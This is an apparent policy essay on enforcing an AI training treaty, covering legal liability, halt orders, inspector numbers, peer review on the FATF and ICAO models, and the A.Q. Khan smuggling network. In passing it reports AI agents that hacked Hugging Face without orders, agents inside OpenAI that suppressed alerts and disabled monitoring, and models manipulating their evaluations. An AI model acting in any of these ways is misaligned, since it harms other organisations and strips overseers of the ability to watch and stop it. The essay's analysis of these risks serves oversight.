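Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those orders could matter more than the fine, but they will take time. The suit came 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, and in the complaint he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

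### Who is guilty when nobody gave the order

Prison terms avoid the problem Shavell described, because a person with no money can still lose their freedom. An executive also can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer. But serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to hacks by AI agents because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider charges under the current law for these hacks, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a confession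 if they had described employees instead of agents, but his comparison doesn't identify anyone prosecutors could charge.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, argued in the same article that a company can plead ignorance only once, and that after several such hacks it must know what its agents can do. That is a good argument that a company was reckless, meaning that it ignored a known risk, but the hacking law generally requires more than recklessness. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). Sokhansanj suggests in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) that Congress may need to act.

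Civil law is further ahead. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, cited this rule when it sued OpenAI over the intrusion in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users and asked the court to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), but as a civil case it can't send him to prison.

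An AI agent with access to a company's chips could start a treaty-banned training run that no human had ordered. If the law punished only intentional training, prosecutors would have nobody to charge.

American food law offers a way around this. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to, not that he intended it. His fine was $250. Courts have since imposed harsher sentences, including three months in jail for each of two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

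An implementing law could similarly require each large developer to name a senior officer responsible for its chips, and make it a crime for that officer to fail to prevent a banned run. This could punish someone who did everything reasonable. The Court in *Park* allowed executives to argue in their defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation, and an AI law could add a defence for officers who had installed the required controls and reported the run immediately. Without such a defence, an officer who discovered a violation would have a strong reason to hide it.

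### Fines that need a jury

Even a large fine deters little if the agency can't collect it. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud through its own in-house judges. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases, and the Court ruled that these include cases seeking fines meant to punish fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could call into question more than 200 statutes.

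A second ruling limited the effect of the first. The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T $57 million over its handling of customers' location data, and AT&T argued that it had a right to a jury. On June 4, 2026, the Court ruled 8–1 against the company. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the agency's order was lawful because it was not binding. A company can refuse to pay, without interest or any other penalty, until the Justice Department sues and proves the whole case again before a jury.

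An AI agency could use the same procedure, but doing so would weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, if the Justice Department took only half the agency's cases to court, the company's chance of paying would fall from 20% to 10%, and the fine needed to deter it would rise to $20 billion. The department might also decline to sue a company the president favoured. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency bring its own lawsuits, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions.

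The agency might be able to impose fines without a jury. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed an agency to impose fines itself for breaches of workplace safety rules, partly because those rules had no equivalent in older common law. *Jarkesy* distinguished that decision without overruling it. A cap on training runs has no obvious common-law equivalent either, but a careful legislator would not rely on courts accepting that argument.

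### Orders to stop

The right to a jury generally covers fines and damages, not orders to stop doing something. This helps with enforcing a treaty, because punishing a violation afterwards is little use if the danger is superintelligence. At the training speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in 2.8 hours, so an order that arrived 118 days later would be too late to prevent that.

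In the United States, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, but the government would still need lawyers, evidence and an available judge. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can punish disobedience with daily fines or jail. The European Commission can withdraw models from the market, but this power would not clearly cover a secret training run, and recalling a model would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

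Mining law lets officials act faster. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine can order workers out immediately, and the operator can contest the order later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a similar power to close surface mines before any hearing, since operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An implementing law could let inspectors stop a training job in the same way, with a hearing within a few days.

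Inspectors would sometimes halt a training run by mistake, but the government could afford to refund the developer for the idle chips. At 2025 rental prices, 100,000 idle H100s cost about $5 million to $7 million a day. Developers also save copies of a model throughout training, so most runs could resume close to where they stopped.

Some companies can obey shutdown orders quickly. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below even the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. OpenAI also stops any process that triggers a security alert if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

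The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and in July OpenAI did not know for days that it needed to give one. The system also has to work even if the models it is meant to stop interfere with it. Boone noted that in October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator should therefore test the halt system with unannounced drills and make sure someone outside the company, such as the data-centre operator, can cut power to the chips by hand.

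Cutting the power also works when the company refuses to cooperate, but the government has to know where the chips are. Investigators must find an unregistered cluster before the government can order its owner to shut it down.

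## Measuring whether a state can enforce

A government can pass good laws and still have too few people to apply them. Other parties to an AI treaty would want to know about such a shortage before relying on that government. The OPCW counts laws for chemical weapons, but a similar count for AI wouldn't show the shortage, so counting inspectors is a better start.

### How many inspectors a country needs

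The number of inspectors depends on how many sites there are and how much work each one takes:

inspectors = sites × person-days per site per year ÷ working days per inspector per year

Suppose a country has 500 declared data centres, and inspecting each one takes 40 person-days a year, including travel and reports. An inspector who works 200 days a year can cover five sites, so the country needs 100 inspectors. Forty days is a fairly generous estimate. The IAEA's inspectors spend roughly 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 20 for each declared nuclear facility, not counting office work.

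If a state posted two resident inspectors at every site, as the United States does at nuclear plants, it would need 1,000 people for the 500 sites, and they would be present only during working hours. An inspector works about 1,600 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so keeping one on duty around the clock takes five or six people. Keeping two on duty at every site would take about 5,500. Training runs continue overnight, so most of the monitoring would have to be done with cameras and automatic logs.

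If the country had 5,000 small clusters and inspecting each took four person-days a year, it would need another 100 inspectors. Nobody knows how many small clusters there really are. The formula also leaves out the lawyers, the analysts who trace sales and the engineers who review training code.

### The agencies that would do the work

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would most likely employ the chip inspectors, since it already enforces the chip export controls. BIS head Kessler told a House committee in July that its enforcement unit has 299 positions and $122 million for 2026 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). A hundred inspectors would take up a third of those positions, and the unit already has more cases and leads than it can handle. Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" but asked for 669 positions and $301 million, a little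 more than double the 2026 levels.

In its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested $303 million for the whole agency, and Congress gave it $235 million. It requested $450 million for 2027 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). The congressional watchdog GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, or about 17 a year. At that pace, adding 1,000 resident inspectors would take about 60 years.

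The bureau's staff abroad has grown faster, from a very low base. It had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). A year later, Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials there and asked for 65. Penalties have grown faster still, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a few large settlements can produce a jump like that, so penalties are a poor measure of how much an agency can handle.

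The American office that tests frontier models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is far smaller than the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISSI was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that a loan brings this year's total to about $15 million, and that the UK institute has more than three times the staff. A bill before the House in June would have raised CAISSI's budget to $20 million.

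The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but its work is more visible. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by its American counterpart. The institute gives the UK technical skill that a treaty regulator could use, although its staff can't order a company to open a data centre to inspectors.

The EU's AI Office has legal powers but few people to use them. It employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A July article gave a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*),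 but it isn't clear how much these groups overlap. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If 40 people only visited data centres, and there were 500 to visit, each site would get 16 person-days a year and nobody would be left to examine models.

The AI Act has only weak authority over unreleased models, and more staff would not fix that. The New York Times found that this weakness left enforcement unclear in the case of the Hugging Face intrusion, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

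National authorities enforce most of the act's other rules. The act requires member states to give them adequate resources and skilled staff, and to check every year that they have enough (European Commission, *Article 70*). Governments had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by August 2025. Seven months later, the Commission's list had contacts for only eight of the 27 countries (Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The list may lag behind the appointments, but it gives little reason to think the other 19 countries were ready to carry out inspections.

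China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, shares responsibility for AI policy with several ministries, and there seems to be no published count of the staff who would enforce a treaty. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, but that is weak evidence of whether it could find a hidden computing cluster. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, an endorsement by the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

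### Pay, borrowed experts and political control

Some inspectors would need skills that governments struggle to hire for. American federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even average AI specialists, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Governments also compete with each other for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two people left the EU's AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

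Most inspection work doesn't require an AI researcher, so the pay gap matters less than it seems to. A technician can count chips and check serial numbers. With one specialist for every four technicians, a force of 100 would need only 20 specialists, and paying them $1 million each would cost $20 million a year. That is small for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it is twice what CAISI gets, and Congress would have to lift the pay limit.

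Ordinary federal recruitment takes about 100 days and a security clearance another two to six months or more, according to *US Tech Force* (2026), an article from the Institute for Law & AI. An inspector who applied on the day the MIRI draft entered into force would probably start after its 120-day deadline for registering chips.

Borrowing engineers from companies would be quicker. The programme described in that article aims to recruit 1,000 technologists a year for terms of one or two years. About thirty companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, can nominate employees and offer training, and most of the managers may come from them. Nominees must leave their jobs or take unpaid leave, but the programme expects them to be able to keep their unvested shares. This is tolerable for the programme's main purpose, modernising government computers, but an inspector who owned shares in a laboratory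 and hoped to return to it would be much harder to trust.

Political control is a problem even for an agency with excellent staff. Transformer reported that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials that month about the reported order. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Beijing would have little reason to believe what an agency close to the president found about American companies, though such an agency might well act faster. ABC News noted that some people think the arrangement could also bring the centre more influence and money.

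### How the Financial Action Task Force grades governments

Governments already grade each other on how well they control private companies. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and more than 200 jurisdictions have agreed to follow its standards, although these are not a treaty. Officials from other countries compare each jurisdiction's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations and rate it on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. Then they visit for about two weeks, question regulators, police and banks, and rate 11 practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors win convictions for money laundering. FATF members debate the draft report before publishing it.

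The FATF introduced the separate ratings for results in 2013, after years of looking mainly at laws. In the next round of evaluations, a country went into closer review if it had poor ratings on 20 of the recommendations or the lowest rating on six of the outcomes. It usually had a year to improve. If it failed, the FATF could agree an action plan with it and put it on a public "grey list" until it had completed the plan. The FATF also keeps a shorter "black list", which in 2025 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and warns other countries to treat dealings with those on it as high-risk.

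The ratings show that laws are easier to improve than results. In a 2022 review of its own standards, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. About half the countries had the necessary laws on company ownership, an area that matters for catching front companies, but only 9% were getting good results in this area.

There is good evidence that the lists lead countries to change their laws. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner, partly because banks treated them as riskier. Kida and Paetzold estimated in an IMF paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), that grey-listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

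The evidence on enforcement is thinner. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 actions to get off it. During that time its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. For years before that, the authorities had repeatedly detained and released him. The pressure probably helped, though Pakistan had a strong incentive to concentrate on the cases foreigners were watching.

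The United States improved its law on company ownership and then stopped applying most of it. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gave the country the lowest possible ratings in this area, for both law and results. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the legal rating in 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting.

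Undercover tests can show what ratings miss. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, whose governments had largely written those rules.

Even perfect compliance would not prove that the rules prevent crime. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while confiscations remain small and nobody measures how much crime the system prevents.

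### How the UN audits aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. A government first answers several hundred questions about its own system and supplies documents. ICAO uses this and other information on risk to decide where to send auditors, who interview officials and check records such as airline licences. The government then submits a plan to correct any problems the auditors find. Its score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers.

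The questions cover eight elements, from basic legislation to staff, inspections and the correction of known dangers. The world average was a little under 70% in the early 2020s. Countries tend to score highest on legislation and lowest on qualified technical staff, much as in finance.

ICAO publishes a warning if its auditors find that a regulator has let airlines fly without meeting minimum standards and the government doesn't fix this promptly. It issued one for Thailand in June 2015, after finding that officials had not checked airlines properly before licensing them. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new regulator, brought in British advisers and made its airlines qualify again. In 2017 the regulator banned international flights by about a dozen airlines that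 had not yet requalified, and ICAO lifted the warning that October. This real change in enforcement took more than two years under heavy commercial pressure.

Countries with higher ICAO scores tend to have fewer accidents, but they also tend to be richer, so the audits may not be the cause. A country can also score well despite a serious weakness. The United States scored well above the world average, yet its regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers' engineers would run the same risk, and a questionnaire might not reveal it.

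### What a review would score for AI

Others have already proposed similar reviews for AI. Besides the certification plan by Trager and colleagues, at least two proposals are based on finance. Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* recommended the financial model for the G7's work on AI. The think tank SCSP proposed that countries review each other's AI regulators, with market consequences for those that break the rules.

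For a treaty like the MIRI draft, reviewers could give separate marks for law and practice:

| Task | Law | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Owners of covered clusters must register | Share of randomly chosen sales that reviewers can trace to a registered chip |
| Checking cloud customers | Providers must identify owners and report large jobs | Share of undercover customers that providers refuse or report |
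| Inspecting sites | Inspectors can enter with consent or a warrant | Time from selection to entry, and trained inspectors per site |
| Finding hidden clusters | The agency can use sales, customs and electricity records | Share of secretly planted test clusters that it finds within 90 days |
| Stopping a run | Officials can order an immediate halt | Time until the chips stop in an unannounced drill |
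| Resisting pressure | The director has a fixed term and must publish findings | Number of findings that ministers delayed or overruled |

The treaty should set a minimum mark for each practical task rather than average these marks, because a failure at any stage can let an illegal run proceed. If a government had a 90% chance of success at each of four necessary and independent steps, its chance of succeeding at all four would be only about 66%. A country could also raise its average by passing another law.

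Planted clusters would give the most direct evidence, since reviewers would know how many there were to find. But an agency that found all 20 planted clusters could still be missing up to about 14% of such clusters, at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for random checks of machines. To show that it missed fewer than 1%, it would have to find about 300 in a row. A review could therefore identify weak regulators fairly cheaply, but no affordable test could show that a regulator would never fail, which is the standard Scher and colleagues set.

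Reviews would also have to be frequent. The FATF now aims to evaluate each country every six years. If the FLOP needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, it would fall by a factor of 729 between reviews. A short annual check of staff numbers, drills and planted clusters would be more useful than a long report that was out of date by the time members adopted it.

### Wagman's proposal

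In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who used to chair the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on when to slow or pause specified work. They would do so if early warning signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Such signs include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual increases in chip use. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side prefers to comply.

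Her May article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), draws most clearly on financial supervision. It argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure, and it proposes shared norms, independent panels to assess companies and states, and market access for those that comply. Her September proposal keeps the idea of penalizing cheating, but its central device, an agreed trigger for slowing down, does not come from financial supervision. The FATF grades countries against standing rules, gives them months or years to improve, and has no comparable emergency mechanism.

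Wagman says the financial system changed behaviour at scale. It did change laws and what banks do, but its effect on crime is much less certain. Her triggers also depend on the capacity that a review would measure, because a government that didn't know how many chips its companies were using would honestly report no unusual increase. She supports placing inspectors inside the laboratories, which would help with the biggest developers but not with anyone hiding from the regulator.

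The FATF's penalty is harder to copy. Grey-listing hurts a country because foreign banks react to it, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be losing access to chips and cloud services. That would worry France or Singapore far more than the United States or China, neither of which the FATF has ever grey-listed. The United States and China would have more influence over each other before the treaty entered into force, because each could block that step until the other's regulator had hired its inspectors and passed the practical tests.

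## The A.Q. Khan network and national laws on private suppliers

From the late 1980s until 2003, a group of engineers and traders led by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Most of the countries they worked in had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet much of what the group did there broke no local law. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) attributed the group's long success partly to weak export controls.

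### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch contractor on a programme that enriched uranium with centrifuges. The Dutch authorities were growing suspicious of him by the autumn of 1975, according to a book extract published by Simon & Schuster. He left for Pakistan that December with knowledge of the designs and the companies that supplied them. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

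Khan then bought equipment in Europe for Pakistan's own bomb. One supplier was Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman he had known since the 1960s. A court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison in 1985. According to Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted*, an appeals court reduced this the following year to a suspended sentence and a fine because prosecutors had not proved that he intended the goods for nuclear use. Intent is often hard to prove when goods also have ordinary uses.

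Khan later used his contacts to sell as well as buy. His main middleman was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. Tahir told Malaysian investigators that he shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and that an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases. Libya's order was far larger. It was for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which would have needed about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*

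### One part's journey to the BBC China

Some of the parts for Libya came from a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, with about 30 permanent staff. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) traces their route, so a reader can follow a single aluminium part and ask at each stop whether anyone had broken the law.

The factory bought its aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The police called the metal uncontrolled, but some of it was on a nuclear-related control list, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*. The sale may still have been lawful, because the invoice dates from June 2002 and Singapore's strategic goods law took effect in January 2003.

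**Malaysia.** The factory belonged to SCOPE, a subsidiary of the oil services company Scomi. Tahir arranged the contract, worth $3.42 million, and Scomi said nobody had told it what the parts were for, Arab News reported. Tahir sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to advise on production. Tinner took back the drawings for each part once it was finished, and told staff he was protecting trade secrets. The police found that Malaysia's atomic energy law did not cover such parts and concluded that SCOPE had done nothing illegal. They had a reason to prefer that conclusion, since the prime minister's son part-owned the company, according to the Taipei Times (2008). But their reading of the law is plausible, because Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010.

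SCOPE sent four shipments to a Dubai trading company between December 2002 and August 2003. *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (Dunne, 2012) explains that the country had no strategic trade law before 2007. Few other countries had a comprehensive one in 2003. A false customs form might have been an offence, but sending the parts on to Libya apparently needed no strategic trade licence.

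The part left Dubai on the BBC China, a German-owned ship flying the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2004). On the high seas, generally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, so the US Navy would normally have needed Antigua's consent to board. Instead, the German authorities learned of the cargo, someone contacted the owner, and an American warship escorted the ship to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*.

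**Italy.** Officials in Taranto removed five containers on October 4, 2003, but it is unclear which law they used. The EU's export rules for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) did not cover goods in transit until 2009.

The part never reached Libya. Libya had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was hiding its enrichment work from the IAEA, so its government committed the clearest violation on the supply route.

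No customs service had noticed anything unusual. American and British intelligence officers had spent years penetrating the network but caught only the factory's fourth shipment. Tahir claimed that other equipment for Libya stayed on the same ship and that another shipment got through two weeks later.

Export laws did not always stop suppliers either. Malaysiakini's *Japans nuclear trail leads to Malaysia* reports that Japan refused Mitutoyo a licence to export a measuring device with possible nuclear uses, but that investigators suspected executives of exporting the device anyway.

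Swiss law applied to Tinner's work at the Malaysian factory. He, his brother and his father pleaded guilty in Switzerland to helping Libya's weapons programme, including by supplying goods and expertise in Malaysia and the Emirates. A law implementing an AI treaty should likewise apply to citizens abroad, so that an engineer can't avoid it by working in a country without such a law.

### Who was punished

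The network had more than 50 key people, according to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*. The table gives the main outcomes.

| Country | People | Law used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner | War Matériel Act | 2012: 50 and 41 months for the sons, already served; 24 months suspended for the father |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | Export control law | 2008: five and a half years, with no return to prison, and a €3.5 million payment |
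| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser | Non-proliferation and nuclear energy laws; forgery | 2007: suspended terms totalling 18 years, three years' correctional supervision, and confiscation |
| South Africa | Daniel Geiges | Non-proliferation and nuclear energy laws | 2008: 13 years, suspended |
| Netherlands | Henk Slebos | Export control law | 2009: 18 months, six of them suspended, and €135,000 in fines |
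| United Kingdom | Abu Bakar Siddiqui | Export control law | 2001: suspended sentence and a fine |
| Malaysia | Tahir | Internal Security Act | Four years' detention; never charged |
| Malaysia | SCOPE's directors and employees | None | Never tried |
| Turkey | Alleged suppliers | Unclear | Case unfinished in 2012 |
| Pakistan | Khan | None | Pardon and house arrest; never tried |

Stop Wapenhandel's *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman* (2009) and the Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* record that the Dutch and British cases concerned supplies to Pakistan. The length of Marco Tinner's sentence is taken from The Express Tribune's *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates* (2012). Albright and Rietz give 2.4 years, and they mention no prosecution in the Emirates.

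Germany had adequate laws, but its prosecutors could not get enough evidence. Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006 because the government had withheld documents, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. For the second, prosecutors made 15 requests for help abroad, and only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia responded properly, according to the US Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008). The United States and Britain were among those that answered partly or not at all. Time reported that Malaysia would not let Tahir travel, and that his written statement was inadmissible because German defendants have the right to question their accusers. The prosecutors settled the case. South Africa fared better, and its National Prosecuting Authority (2007) thanked six foreign governments for their help, including those of the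 United States and Britain.

In Switzerland, the government itself hindered the prosecution of the Tinners. They had signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company in June 2003, and the US government pressed Swiss ministers to treat them leniently. The ministers secretly ordered officials to destroy about 900,000 files. Prosecutors rebuilt their case from copies that turned up elsewhere. The judges thought the agreed sentences were too light but accepted them because a full trial might have failed.

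Malaysia used detention without trial to make up for its lack of an export law. According to Dawn, a minister said Tahir would not go to court because his offences were "at an international level". Detention kept Tahir out of business for four years, but no court tested the evidence against him.

The financial penalties were also weak. Lerch's payment roughly equalled what he had earned from the network. Under Becker's formula, a penalty equal to the gain deters only someone who is certain of being caught.

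### How much Pakistan's government knew

The legal gaps in Malaysia and Dubai existed regardless of who directed Khan. In Pakistan, however, his sales were a failure of control only if the government had not approved them.

Khan confessed in February 2004, saying he had acted without authorisation, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports that Khan withdrew the confession in 2008 and claimed that the government had known everything. Pakistan refused to let the IAEA or foreign governments question Khan, who died in 2021, so outsiders could not test either account.

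Albright and Rietz believe that Khan acted outside government authority in Iran and Libya and went beyond what the government had approved in North Korea. They give his later story little credit because he was trying to restore his reputation. However, Tahir told the Malaysian police that uranium and complete centrifuges had been flown to Libya directly from Pakistan. He was repeating what Khan had told him, but if this is true, someone let very sensitive cargo out of a guarded laboratory and onto an aircraft.

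That person could have been following orders, taking bribes or simply afraid to question a national hero. Pakistan's official explanation is that successive governments overlooked Khan's corruption because of his standing and his contribution to national security. This seems the most likely explanation for the Libyan sales. The dealings with North Korea are harder to explain that way, because Pakistan was buying missiles from North Korea, which gave the state its own motive for a trade. Foreign governments have been similarly unsure about China's relationship with Li Fangwei, a businessman accused of supplying missile parts to Iran.

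If the official explanation is right, Pakistan created its own weakness by exempting one programme from ordinary supervision. A government that exempts a favoured AI laboratory from inspection would run the same risk. Pakistan's parliament passed an export control law in September 2004 with prison terms of up to 14 years, according to NTI, but a strict law does little to stop someone whom officials are afraid to inspect.

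### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council responded to the danger of private proliferation with Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The Council used its power to bind every UN member, so no country had to ratify the resolution. It requires states to prohibit private actors from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to enforce the prohibition. States must also control related goods, including goods passing through their ports and sales arranged by brokers.

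These duties cover the gaps in Malaysia and Dubai. They fit Pakistan less well, because the resolution defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority. If Pakistan had authorised Khan's sales, the ban on private dealing would not have applied to him.

By October 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had reported on their laws, according to the 1540 Committee (2025), which oversees the resolution. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) adds that 157 had named a contact point. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts. Some members' objections had also kept the experts away from events meant to help governments, according to the UK government's *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all states to fully implement* (2025). The committee must complete a full review by December 2027.

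A report to the committee is poor evidence that a country's controls work. In its 2004 report, filed within about a year of the BBC China seizure, Malaysia admitted no weaknesses and declined assistance, according to the non-proliferation researcher Stephanie Lieggi. It took another six years to pass a law, the Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), which covered exports, transit, transhipment and brokering. Even then, diplomats in Malaysia expected officials to hesitate to block a shipment without clear proof that it was for a weapon.

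The Emirates told the committee in December 2004 that a draft law was nearly ready. They adopted it in August 2007, after the United States threatened tighter licensing for countries that served as smuggling routes. In March 2012 they still had not published the list of controlled goods, and Dunne points out that officials could not fully enforce the law without it. Lieggi notes that Malaysian ports became noticeably more popular with smugglers after Dubai tightened its controls, so some of the trade had moved.

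Only six of the eleven members of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN have export control laws, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). At a forum in Manila in March 2026, officials repeatedly said that control lists and licensing procedures don't show whether a system works.

### Chip brokers, cloud resellers and model weights

A broker who smuggles AI chips works much as Tahir did, with a front company, a busy port and a plausible story for the supplier. A Security Council resolution modelled on 1540 could oblige trading hubs to pass laws against this even if they stayed outside an AI treaty, provided none of the five permanent members vetoed it. Judging by Malaysia and the Emirates, those laws might take three to six years. Malaysia already has a law it can use, and in July 2025 its trade ministry relied on the 2010 act to require permits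 for exporting or transhipping American AI chips.

Leading AI chips are easier to track than the parts Khan's network supplied, because they come from so few factories that governments could count the chips as they are made. That was never possible for the aluminium parts for Libya's plant, which many ordinary workshops could make. When Tahir dropped a plan to produce them in Turkey, he found a small firm in Malaysia. Chips are also easier to recognise. Malaysia's nuclear experts could not tell from photographs what the seized parts were for, whereas a broker selling H100s can hardly claim not to know what they are, though the broker can still claim not to know who will use them.

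Once a chip has left the factory, it is harder to control than a centrifuge part, because a smuggled server is ready to use when it arrives. The parts on the BBC China could not have made a complete centrifuge, so stopping one consignment could hold up the whole plant.

Customs officers have nothing to seize from a cloud reseller whose customers use the chips remotely, so the law has to cover the service itself, as Swiss law covered Tinner's technical advice. The regulator has one advantage, because a provider can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas nobody could recall the three shipments that had already left Malaysia.

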